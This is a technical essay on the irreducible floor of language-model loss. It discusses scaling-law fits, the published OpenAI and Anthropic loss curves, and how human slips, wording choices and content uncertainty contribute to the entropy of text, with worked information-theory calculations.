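The fitted floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the loss with two shrinking terms and no constant. Taken literally, that formula puts the floor at zero, yet it fitted the later stages of training well. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 paper's way of joining the size and data terms. In most of its tests, the combined formula predicted the losses of larger runs better than Chinchilla's did. In one test that used only part of the available runs, its error on the most distant predictions was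 about a sixth of Chinchilla's.

Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that simple power laws were not exact. When they fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to the lowest losses at each level of compute, the small, medium and large runs gave different slopes. They left this curvature for future work. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training setup and the fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. The paper also varied these choices on its own models and found the results sensitive to them.

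### Is the constant the entropy of text?

Even a perfect fit would leave open whether E is the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", and later work has repeated this. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, defines E as the entropy of the process that generated the data.

The argument starts with an exact decomposition of a model's loss into the loss of the best possible predictor, the extra loss of the best network with N parameters, and the extra loss from imperfect training. The best possible predictor gives the true probabilities, so its loss is exactly the entropy.

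The formula then replaces both extra losses with terms that shrink to zero, and this is an assumption. Suppose that networks of a certain design never learn some regularity, however large they become. Their extra loss would level off at some constant c, and the fit would give

E = entropy + c

The training curve alone could not separate the text's true entropy from the error left by patterns that no model in the family can learn. For example, if no model could find the rule behind Palada and Malone's string of primes, the fitted curve would level off well above the string's true entropy rate of zero, and the constant would look like irreducible randomness.

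One reply is that language models are too flexible for this to matter. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Large enough language models should therefore be able to come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, and c should be zero.

This is a good reason to expect that the loss of ever larger, ideally trained networks would approach the entropy for the context they can see, but a much weaker reason to trust a fitted value of E. The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and the necessary network may be far larger than any that people will build. If only much larger models learn some regularity, the loss would also fall again after seeming to level off, and a curve fitted to smaller models would miss that fall.

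Context length also limits what E measures. Hoffmann and colleagues defined their best possible predictor as one that sees at most a fixed number of preceding tokens, so even if every other assumption held, E would be the entropy given that much context, averaged over positions in the text. The entropy rate allows unlimited context and may be lower. Tests by Scheibner and colleagues suggest that it is lower for web pages, because their models' losses were still falling at 10,000 characters.

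The fitted floor, E, is higher than the entropy of the text if the models fail to learn a regularity or see too little context, and a poor fit can make it too high or too low. The loss measured on new text is an upper bound on the entropy, but E is an extrapolation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### What the exponents reveal about the text

The floor would be easier to locate if researchers could derive the exponents from the statistics of language instead of fitting them together with E. Hoffmann and colleagues cited a result that the size exponent should be 1/2 for two-layer networks, but they measured 0.34 in their much deeper ones.

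*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small transformer language models on educational web pages and on simpler sequences derived from language to study how exponents depend on the text. The simplest sequences kept only the statistics of neighboring pairs of tokens. The size exponent stayed close to 0.5 in all cases, but the data exponent changed steadily with the approximate entropy of the text. A data exponent measured on one kind of text therefore can't safely be used for another. The paper also criticizes Chinchilla's formula for often fitting significantly worse than other methods and for lacking theoretical support.

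Hilberg's conjecture adds a term for context. In the weaker version that Dębowski described, k characters contain about B kᵝ + h k of information, where β is between 0 and 1 and h is the entropy rate. The uncertainty about the next character is the rate at which this total grows:

h + β B kᵝ⁻¹

The second part shrinks as the context k grows, just as Chinchilla's terms shrink with size and data. But Chinchilla's formula has no term for context, so if all the models in an experiment have the same context length, this part is the same in every run and becomes part of E. Making the models larger would not remove it, but giving them longer contexts could.

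### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, which let the public follow the pretraining loss of a leading company's models over several years for the first time. The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. More recent models are below 0.8, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

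GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, meaning it was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. A model with a loss of 0.76 has a perplexity of 2.1. Both models' losses are far below 1.69 and 1.82, but they do not refute either value, because code is easier to predict than Chinchilla's mixture of web pages, books and news, and the tokenizers differ.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, and a zero loss would mean that the model predicted every token of the code with certainty. Neither rate can last, but the data don't show where the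 decline will slow.

The acceleration also doesn't fit Chinchilla's formula with fixed constants. If model size and data grow at a steady percentage rate, the formula predicts ever smaller improvements. Either the companies scaled up much faster than before or they changed how they train, for example with better data or network designs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than people tend to assume. Better methods therefore probably account for much of the progress at Anthropic. Neither company has published the model sizes and amounts of data needed to fit the formula to its curve. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates.

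According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss curve Kaplan published on December 4 runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and drops sharply at the last one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

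#### Doubts about the measurements

The tokenizer is part of the problem. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose a way to correct for such differences.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens that each carry more information. Without a correction, the change would probably have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it would not explain why the loss has fallen so fast since February 2026.

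Another weakness is that the test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All of the text was newer than the models' training data. After a correction for tokenizers, the losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's objection about code, although OpenAI's models may behave differently from open-weight ones. The correlation also doesn't show how far the models are from the floor on each kind of text.

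The fast decline may be partly a one-off. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that period through post-training and reasoning. If ideas for better pretraining accumulated in the meantime, the company may now be working through them, and the loss would fall more slowly once they ran out.

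#### The floor is still unknown

In a post proposing limits based on loss, Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of the test data. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the four difficulties Pachocki raises for the proposal.

The floor determines how much a given improvement means. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10, a reduction of 38%. If the floor is 0.68, the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, a reduction of 75%, and the model is close to the best possible prediction of this code. The published losses are consistent with either floor.

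The measurements do rule out a floor for this code only a little below 0.91 nats per token, which someone could have inferred from the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss seemed to be leveling off. Later models have reached a loss about 0.15 nats below GPT-4's. A plateau that lasts for years can come from the limits of the methods in use, and the same could be true of the next one. If the measurements are sound, the floor for OpenAI's code is below 0.76 nats per token, but they provide no lower bound except zero.

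### Code and prose

OpenAI's curve says little about the floor for ordinary writing. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on many kinds of text, in bits per byte, which avoids the problem of tokenizers:

| Text | Chinchilla's loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Computer code from GitHub | 0.34 |
| Legal texts | 0.48 |
| Web pages | 0.67 |
| Film and television subtitles | 0.87 |
| Technical support chat | 1.03 |

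The chat took three times as many bits per byte as the code. As with Greene's figures for news and *Finnegans Wake*, these are total losses, and some of the differences may come from how much of each kind of text was in the training data. Still, the differences make it unlikely that one constant could describe all human writing. The 1.69 and 1.82 nats are averages for one mixture, which included about 45% general web pages, 30% books and 4% code. A mixture with more code would probably have a lower constant, even if people wrote the same way as before.

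The amount of human error probably also differs between code and everyday writing. Programmers run and test their code, and colleagues often review it, so many typing errors are fixed before the code reaches a company's repository. People send most chat messages without checking them. So even if we knew the exact floor for OpenAI's code, we could not infer from it how much entropy human mistakes add to everyday writing.

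## How much of the floor is uncertainty, choice of words and mistakes

Mistakes are only one reason text is hard to predict. Someone reading a match report may not know which team won. They also can't be sure whether the reporter will write "won" or "triumphed", and they are unlikely to expect a typo such as "wno". To estimate how much mistakes add to the floor, we have to separate them from uncertainty about what the text will report and from the writer's choice of words.

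### Content, wording and slips

The content of a text is what the writer reports, including facts, events and opinions. The wording is the exact string of characters the writer means to type. A slip makes the printed text differ from that string. One practical test is to show writers the passage again. If they would change it without having learned anything new, it contains a slip.

A dialect spelling passes this test, because a British writer who types "colour" intends that spelling. Software that counts errors often mistakes such spellings for errors. Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov, in *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages*, searched web pages for a list of known misspellings and checked samples of the results by hand. In the cleanest English pages, 206 of 1,000 supposed errors were correct standard words, largely because the dictionary used to make the list did not always contain both the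 British and the American spelling. In their German figures, they also counted Swiss pages as faulty for writing "ss" where Germans write "ß".

Some misspellings are deliberate, so they are not slips either. Ringlstetter and colleagues found web pages with long lists of misspelled keywords, apparently put there to attract search engines.

When a writer sincerely states a false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the error is part of the content rather than a slip. Similarly, "definately" is part of the intended wording if the writer believes that is the correct spelling. The share of entropy that comes from slips therefore excludes most systematic errors, which fall under content or wording.

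A copying error can be a slip, or it can be what the writer meant to write. If a clerk reads "1847" correctly but types "1874", that is a slip. If the clerk misreads the date as "1874", they mean to write the wrong year. A second clerk who faithfully copies the first one's work also means to write the wrong year, and that error is predictable from the first copy.

The border between slips and beliefs is not always this clear. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* describes human mistakes as a range, from misspelled and skipped words through small logical errors to political views that people wrongly hold for decades. Slips turn into beliefs somewhere along that range, but at no obvious point. Counting a case as a belief instead of a slip changes the sizes of the floor's parts but not their total.

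### The decomposition

Let C be what the predictor knows beforehand, such as the preceding text. Let W be the content, M the intended wording and X the printed text. Assume that M fixes W, so that anyone who knew exactly what the writer meant to type would also know what they meant to report. Then

H(X|C) = H(W|C) + H(M|W,C) + H(X|M,C) − H(M|X,C)

The left-hand side is the floor. The formula comes from writing the joint uncertainty about M and X, given C, in two ways. Starting with the intended wording gives H(M|C) + H(X|M,C), and starting with the printed text gives the equal sum H(X|C) + H(M|X,C). Because M determines W, H(M|C) equals H(W|C) + H(M|W,C). Substituting this and solving for H(X|C) gives the formula.

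Suppose the home team in the match report was equally likely to win or lose. The uncertainty about content, H(W|C), is then 1 bit. Suppose also that the reporter chooses with equal probability between "won" and "triumphed" for a win, and between "lost" and "fell" for a defeat. The choice of wording, H(M|W,C), adds another bit. The third term, H(X|M,C), is the uncertainty about whether and how the reporter will mistype the chosen word.

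The last term, H(M|X,C), is the doubt about the intended wording that remains after reading. For "wno" it is practically zero, so the slip adds all of its bits to the floor. But suppose half of a council's notices should read "the bridge is now open" and half "the bridge is not open", and the typist swaps "now" and "not" 1% of the time. The intended word carries 1 bit, and the slips carry 0.081 bits. After reading a notice, there is still a 1% chance that the council meant the opposite, which is 0.081 bits of doubt. The total is 1 + 0.081 − 0.081 = 1 bit, so the slips make the notices less reliable but no harder to predict.

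On balance, slips can even lower the entropy of text. If a phone's autocorrect always replaces a certain rare word with a common one, the messages sent are more predictable than the ones intended.

### What slips cost

Suppose that 1% of words contain a slip and that each slip takes one of 100 equally likely forms. Whether a given word contains a slip is uncertain by

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.081 bits

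The form of the slip adds log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but only for one word in 100, so it averages 0.066 bits per word. The total is 0.147 bits per word. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, slips add about 0.027 bits per character. This is 2.7% of a floor of one bit per character, or 4.5% of Shannon's lower figure of 0.6.

Individual slips add much more surprisal. A particular misspelling has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under these assumptions, so it adds 13.3 bits to the surprisal of the word itself. The possibility of a slip adds only 0.0145 bits to each of the 99 correct words out of 100. Slips therefore stand out in a list of surprising words, but they are too rare to raise the average much.

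The number of forms a slip can take matters less than one might expect. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* counts 57n + 27 possible single-error misspellings of a word of n letters, if the alphabet includes the hyphen and the apostrophe. These are n omissions, 28(n + 1) insertions, 27n substitutions and n − 1 swaps of neighboring letters. A five-letter word has 312. If all of them were equally likely, slips in 1% of words would add 0.164 bits per word instead of 0.147. With only ten equally likely forms, they would add 0.114.

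Some typing errors are more likely than others. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, collected about 196,000 pairs of search queries in which a user had apparently retyped a misspelled query. Substituted letters made up 39% of the errors, extra letters 33%, missing letters 18% and swapped letters 11%. People often hit a key near the right one, and errors were more common towards the end of a query. A spelling corrector trained on artificial errors with these patterns fixed 57% of the real errors, while one trained on uniformly random errors fixed 44%. The form of a typing error is therefore partly predictable, so its entropy is lower than it would be if 312 possible errors were equally likely.

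Readers can't always tell whether a word is a mistake, and this remaining doubt reduces the entropy due to mistakes a little further. *A Robust Text Processing Technique* reports a calculation that up to 16% of single typing errors in running text produce another real word. *Improving the quality of Persian clinical text* (2024) found a similar proportion by counting errors in medical records, where 1.20% of sentences had a misspelling that was not a word and 0.29% had one that was, so about a fifth of these errors were real words.

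If slips affect 1% of words and 16% of them produce real words, then 0.16% of all words are slips that look like correctly spelled words. If the surrounding text gave no help in spotting them, the uncertainty about whether a word was such a slip would average 0.017 bits, and choosing the intended word from, say, eight candidates would add 0.005 bits. Together, these would reduce the 0.147 bits by about 15%, assuming that the other misspellings are easy to decipher. The surrounding text usually does help, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

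### How often people make mistakes

The share of words with slips affects the estimate much more than the number of forms, and it differs widely between kinds of text.

Ringlstetter and colleagues collected two sets of general English web pages in the early 2000s, each with over 7 million words. They found an average of 2.47 errors per 1,000 words in one set and 2.24 in the other. The true rates were probably about 1.4 times as high, because their lists of errors were incomplete and also left out words of four letters or fewer. PDF documents, which people tend to prepare more carefully, had 1.38 errors per 1,000 words.

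Most of the errors looked like slips. In the first set, 2.31 of the 2.47 errors per 1,000 words could have been typing errors. Only 0.39 could have come from not knowing the spelling, and some errors fit both categories. The lists did not include real words typed by mistake or words left out. These may be common, since in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* the writer reports making both kinds of mistake more often than misspelling a word.

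Error rates are higher in unrevised typing. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) cites older estimates that spelling errors make up 1% to 3% of typewritten text. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues asked 168,960 volunteers to copy 15 sentences each as quickly and accurately as possible. They corrected most of their mistakes but left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) ran a similar test on phones with 37,370 people and found an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%.

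Multiplying an error rate per character by 5.5 gives the rate per word if no word contains more than one error. This is the highest possible rate per word. The table's figures are all based on the same 100 equally likely forms and on the assumptions that all errors are slips and that the phone study also counted characters.

| Text | Words with a slip | Bits per word | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
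| Web pages, cleanest 80% | 0.067% | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Web pages, average | 0.25% | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| The example above | 1% | 0.147 | 0.027 |
| Typewritten text, highest older estimate | 3% | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Copying test on a computer | up to 6.4% | up to 0.77 | up to 0.14 |
| Copying test on a phone | up to 12.7% | up to 1.39 | up to 0.25 |

For ordinary web pages, slips account for around 1% of a floor of one bit per character. For hasty messages that nobody rereads, the share could be ten or twenty times as large. The figures from the copying tests are probably too high for most writing, though, because the volunteers were trying to type fast. In the computer tests, they were also told to memorize each sentence before typing it, so some of the errors were probably failures of memory. One such failure can make several characters wrong, as when someone remembers "large" as "big".

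Grammatical errors are harder to count. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) found that automatic correctors flag too many errors in text not written by language learners, so a count of web errors that relied on them would be too high.

### Separating content from wording

At one bit per character, a word carries 5.5 bits. If 0.147 of these come from slips, more than 5.3 bits are left for content and wording together. We can't tell from the typing studies how those bits divide between the two, because the volunteers did not choose what to write.

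If a hundred people continue the same unfinished story, their texts differ in both what happens next and how they tell it. If a hundred translators work on the same French sentence, the content is roughly fixed, so their texts differ mostly in wording. In principle, subtracting the variation among the translations from the variation among the stories could give a rough idea of how much comes from content.

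Such experiments can underestimate the entropy of wording because they sample too few translations. If all hundred translators produce different versions of a 20-word sentence, the entropy of the sample is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, the maximum for a sample of that size. At 5.5 bits per word, the total entropy of a typical sentence of that length would be 110 bits. To find out how much of this is wording, researchers would have to ask translators for one word at a time or use a statistical model to estimate the probabilities of versions that nobody wrote.

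Translators also vary more than a single writer does, because each has their own habits. And translations are never exactly equivalent. "Triumphed" suggests a more impressive victory than "won", so the choice between them may partly be about content.

Software has the same ambiguity. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that many programs can satisfy the same specification while differing in variable names, formatting or methods. The text of such a program has considerable entropy even if the specification is completely certain.

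Majumdar divides the floor differently, into a part that more context could resolve, such as a missing fact about a patient, and a subjective part that no context could resolve, such as a reader's taste in poetry. As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on published benchmarks. The mathematics scores that have stopped rising are nearly perfect, while most creative writing scores have leveled off well below the maximum. But benchmark scores don't measure entropy, and judges of creative writing may disagree for reasons unrelated to how predictable the text is.

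The two parts add up to the whole floor only if the input and all the missing context together determine every word. Slips break this condition unless we count the movement of the typist's fingers as context. The scheme may work for answers to well-defined questions, but ordinary text needs a third part. Majumdar doesn't estimate either part in bits.

### Tokens that stay hard to predict

Another approach is to look at which tokens a model fails to learn. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and repeatedly measured its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of these tokens, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%.

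Lin and colleagues suggest that the 11% of tokens that were persistently hard probably have high aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness that no predictor could remove. This is a guess based on the loss. A token counted as persistently hard if its loss changed by no more than 0.2 and ended above the average, and any word with several good alternatives could meet those criteria.

They also looked at tokens whose loss fluctuated strongly without settling. Most came from messy material such as timetables, bibliographic references, special symbols and gibberish. In ordinary text, they included common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks. Uncertainty about a departure time is mainly about content, while uncertainty about whether a comma or a dash comes next is mainly about wording. Gibberish may come from a damaged file. So content, wording and mistakes all seem to contribute to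 the uncertainty, even in this small group.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed the training of models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The tokens whose loss stopped changing were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, and the researchers regarded them as already learned. Lin and colleagues object that a loss can also stop changing because the model cannot learn the token. A flat loss curve is compatible with both explanations, so it also matters how high the loss is.

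A high flat curve does not prove randomness either. Xia and colleagues found tokens on which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss kept rising during training, while larger models' loss first rose and then fell. Anyone who tested only the smaller model might have taken those tokens for noise. Scheibner and colleagues found that models learn long-range structure only gradually, so a word may seem random until the model learns to use a clue from several pages earlier.

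In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) compared five training runs on a million tokens of new text. Sudden rises and falls in the loss of individual tokens were surprisingly consistent across runs, so they are unlikely to depend mainly on each run's random starting point. But either the text or a limitation shared by the five models could explain the consistency.

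Xia and colleagues also replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in human texts with random ones, which is an extreme version of random slips. Larger models had a lower loss at every level of noise, although the researchers had expected them to do worse because the text was less like human writing. No model can predict which random token will come next, but it can still lower its loss by recognizing that the text is random and no longer giving high probabilities to sensible continuations. The larger models seem to do this better.

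### Why the loss does not reveal the parts

Even if a model gave every word exactly the right probability, we could not in general tell how much of its loss came from slips.

The notices about the bridge show why. "Now" and "not" could each appear on half the notices in each of two towns, even if one town's typist makes no mistakes and the other's confuses the two words 1% of the time. A perfect predictor would give the same probabilities in both towns. No number of notices would reveal which town they came from, so someone would have to ask the council or look at the bridge to find out.

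Most slips are easier to identify because they produce strings that hardly anyone would type on purpose. For these, a comparison of original and corrected text could give a useful estimate. From the decomposition,

H(X|C) − H(M|C) = H(X|M,C) − H(M|X,C)

The right-hand side is the net contribution of slips to the floor, which equals the entropy of the printed text minus that of the intended text. Researchers could estimate it by comparing a good model's loss on websites before and after human correction, using the collection of corrected websites that *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* released. The result would be approximate, because correctors also change errors that the writers would have defended, and the model may be further from the floor on one version than on the other.

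Comparing two models can identify some of the loss that is not part of the floor. Lin and colleagues took a reference model trained on carefully selected text and subtracted its loss from that of the model they were training. Where the reference model did better on average, the other model evidently still had something to learn. Text that both models predict badly may be random, or it may contain a pattern that both miss.

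### How information about the writer changes the floor

Different kinds of information lower different parts of the floor. Knowing who won the match removes the bit of uncertainty about the result. Knowing that the reporter never writes "triumphed" or "fell" removes the bit about wording, but neither fact would let a reader predict the typo "wno".

Spelling habits can look like random slips until the writer's earlier text reveals them. Suppose one writer in 100 always writes "seperate" and the rest never do. The first time a writer uses the word, there are 0.081 bits of uncertainty about its spelling. That first use shows which kind of writer this is, so there is no uncertainty about later uses. If instead all writers made this mistake at random 1% of the time, the misspelling would be just as common, but there would be 0.081 bits of uncertainty at every use.

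A model must tell the two groups of writers apart to benefit from this. Dalla Riva (2026) studies which hidden distinctions a language model has to preserve to reach the lowest possible loss. A model that treated everyone as the same average writer would incur an extra 0.081 bits of loss on every occurrence of "separate", and this loss would look like the result of random slips.

Corielli (2026), in *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, describes the general condition. Let Z stand for the writer's circumstances, such as their intentions, beliefs and surroundings. The preceding text is sufficient for predicting the next word if knowing Z as well would not change the prediction. In symbols,

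I(next word; Z | preceding text) = 0

where I is the average number of bits by which learning Z would reduce the uncertainty. Corielli considers it typical for this condition to fail, because what people write next depends on much that they have not written down.

A companion paper, *The Need for an External Observer*, illustrates the problem with a sequence of zeros and ones. In one hidden state the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin flip. Suppose the digits have alternated for a while and the probability of the alternating state is now 80%. The best predictor without further information gives the next alternation a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knew the state would have no uncertainty 80% of the time and 1 bit the other 20%, for an average of 0.20 bits. So 0.27 of the 0.47 bits come from not knowing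 the state, and the other 0.20 come from the randomness of the coin flips.

Extra information doesn't reduce uncertainty in every case. If the digits are coin flips, the text-only predictor assigns a 90% probability to a digit that has a 50% chance. Corielli calls this false authority. The predictor's probabilities are still correct on average over all the sequences that look the same so far, and it could do better only with outside evidence. A clue that points to coin flips makes them more likely than the alternating state only if the clue is more than 80% reliable. The alternating state still has a probability of 63% after a clue that is 70% reliable, and 31% after one that is 90% reliable.

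Giving a predictor the author's name would help only a little. The blogger dynomight calculates that about 29 bits are enough to single out one person among some 490 million. If the predictor already had a model of how each of those people writes, the name could therefore save at most 29 bits over the whole text, compared with the 10,000 bits in a text of 10,000 characters at one bit per character. Most of that saving would come early, because the text itself gradually reveals who is writing. Notes on what the writer plans to report could save far more, since they can contain thousands of bits.

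Information about the writer also does little to reduce the bits needed to predict slips, because it doesn't show which word the writer will get wrong next. Dhakal and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of typists left 1.78% of characters wrong and the fastest tenth 0.71%, so knowing a writer's typing speed would improve a predictor's estimate of their error rate. Ringlstetter's web pages allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. The cleanest 80% had 0.67 errors per 1,000 words, which means that the other 20% must have had about 9.7. If each slip could take 100 equally likely forms, a predictor that used the overall average error rate for every page would need 0.041 bits per word for slips. One that knew which group each page belonged to would need 0.039, or 7% less.

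## Why an accurate predictor must give human errors their probability

Slips make up only a small part of the entropy of ordinary web pages. A very accurate predictor still can't ignore them, or any other kind of human error, and the reason follows from two premises:

1. A predictor reaches the lowest possible log loss only if its probabilities match the true ones, given the preceding text.
2. People make errors, so in many contexts the true probability of an error is above zero.

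Expected log loss is lowest when a predictor's probabilities match those of the text it predicts, and unedited human writing contains errors. A predictor with the lowest possible loss therefore gives every error the probability it has in its context. The loss depends only on which characters come next, so "separate" and "seperate" are just two strings that people type with different frequencies.

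The argument holds only if we measure the loss on the same kind of text as the errors in question, because a predictor at the floor for encyclopedia articles may be far above it for chat messages. That text must also still contain the errors, with none filtered out. The loss must be very close to the floor, and how close depends on how common the error is. Even then, the conclusion covers only the model's probabilities, and what the model writes also depends on settings such as temperature.

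### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5 instead of 5/6. If 1/4 + 2/3 follows a page of such sums, a reader who has spotted the rule will expect 3/7. This systematic error adds almost nothing to the entropy floor because the preceding text reveals it, but a predictor has to learn the pattern to reach the floor. If it gives 3/7 a probability of only 1%, the surprisal is 6.64 bits, and the same thing will happen at the next sum.

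Another pupil knows the method but miswrites one answer in a hundred, at random. The best predictor gives the right answer 99% probability and divides the remaining 1% among the wrong answers the pupil might write. It can learn how often these slips happen and what they usually look like, but not when the next one will come, and that uncertainty is part of the floor on its loss.

The size of the floor therefore doesn't show how much error a predictor has to reproduce. For example, two classes might answer questions whose correct answers are single digits. In the first class, every pupil follows the same wrong rule, so all the answers are wrong and their entropy is zero. In the second, each answer is right 90% of the time and otherwise one of the nine wrong digits at random, which gives 0.79 bits per answer. A perfect predictor would give wrong answers a total probability of 100% in the first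 class but only 10% in the second.

Most real errors are between these extremes. A text often reveals only part of what its writer believes, so it may be unclear whether the writer holds even a widely shared misconception.

### The cost of a wrong error rate

How strongly does the loss push a predictor towards the right probability? If an error has a true probability p and the predictor gives it q, the extra loss is

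p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table applies this to two slip rates, 1% of words and 0.25% of words. The second is the average that Ringlstetter and colleagues found on web pages.

| Rate the predictor gives to slips | Extra loss if the true rate is 1%, in nats per word | Extra loss if the true rate is 0.25%, in nats per word |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the true rate | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |
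| Half the true rate | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |
| A tenth of the true rate | 0.014 | 0.0035 |
| One in a million | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite |

Assigning slips almost no probability raises a model's loss by a fair amount, but assigning them half their true probability barely raises it, so training only weakly pushes the model to match the true rate exactly.

Even the larger penalties for underestimating slips can be hard to see in a model's total loss. If slips make up 1% of words and a model gives them one chance in a million, its loss rises by 0.082 nats per word. Liu estimates that a token averages 0.85 words, so this is about 0.07 nats per token. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula put Chinchilla about 0.16 nats per token above the fitted floor, so its gap is large enough to include this penalty. Chinchilla probably didn't underestimate slips this badly, but we can't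 tell from its loss.

A model gains more from learning which typing slips people tend to make than from correcting a small error in their predicted rate. Suppose slips take 100 equally likely forms, and a model assigns slips their correct rate of 1% of words but spreads that probability evenly over 1,000 forms, including those 100. Its extra loss is 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023 nats per word, which is about twelve times the extra loss from predicting half the true rate.

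Mispredicting a systematic error adds far more loss each time the error occurs. If the pupil with the wrong rule has a 95% chance of writing 3/7, and a predictor gives that answer 5%, the extra loss is 2.65 nats. But if answers like this make up only one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by less than 0.0003 nats per token. A predictor can therefore miss a rare systematic error almost entirely and still have a loss very close to the floor.

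### What a small gap guarantees

A result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far a predictor's probabilities can be from the true ones. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With the gap in nats,

total variation ≤ √(gap/2)

If the gap at some point in a text is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so no probability can be wrong by more than 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for common misconceptions, because if half of writers would make a mistake at that point, the predictor must give it a probability between 40% and 60%.

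For a slip with a true probability of 1%, the same bound allows a predicted probability anywhere from 0% to 11%. The formula for extra loss gives a better lower limit, because the extra loss from one error can't exceed the whole gap. But that limit is still only about 1 in 1,900, so the predictor could underestimate the slip's probability by a factor of 19.

A model's measured loss is also an average over many places in the text. An average gap of 0.02 nats could mean 0.02 nats everywhere, or 2 nats at one place in a hundred and none at the others. At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound is 1, the largest difference possible, so it rules out nothing. The average difference over all places still can't exceed 10 percentage points, but the predictor could be badly wrong wherever a particular rare error occurs.

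### How much text would reveal the difference

Another way to judge a gap is by how easily someone could tell the predictor's writing from a person's. If each is equally likely to have written a text, the best possible detector is wrong with probability ½(1 − total variation), as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains. This detector uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under one source divided by its probability under the other.

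Suppose a predictor is perfect except that it makes slips in 0.5% of words, while people make them in 1%. Each slip doubles the odds that a person wrote the text, and each correct word lowers them by about half a percent. By Liu's rule, which divides ln 10 by the gap, reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 1,200 words of human writing, or 1,400 tokens. If the predictor wrote the text, it would take about 1,500 words, or 1,750 tokens, because evidence for the predictor accumulates a little more slowly.

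These are averages, and slips come irregularly. A judge's best strategy with 1,000 words is to count the slips and answer "human" if there are eight or more, but this would still be wrong about 18% of the time. With 100 words, Pinsker's inequality implies that every detector would be wrong at least 34% of the time.

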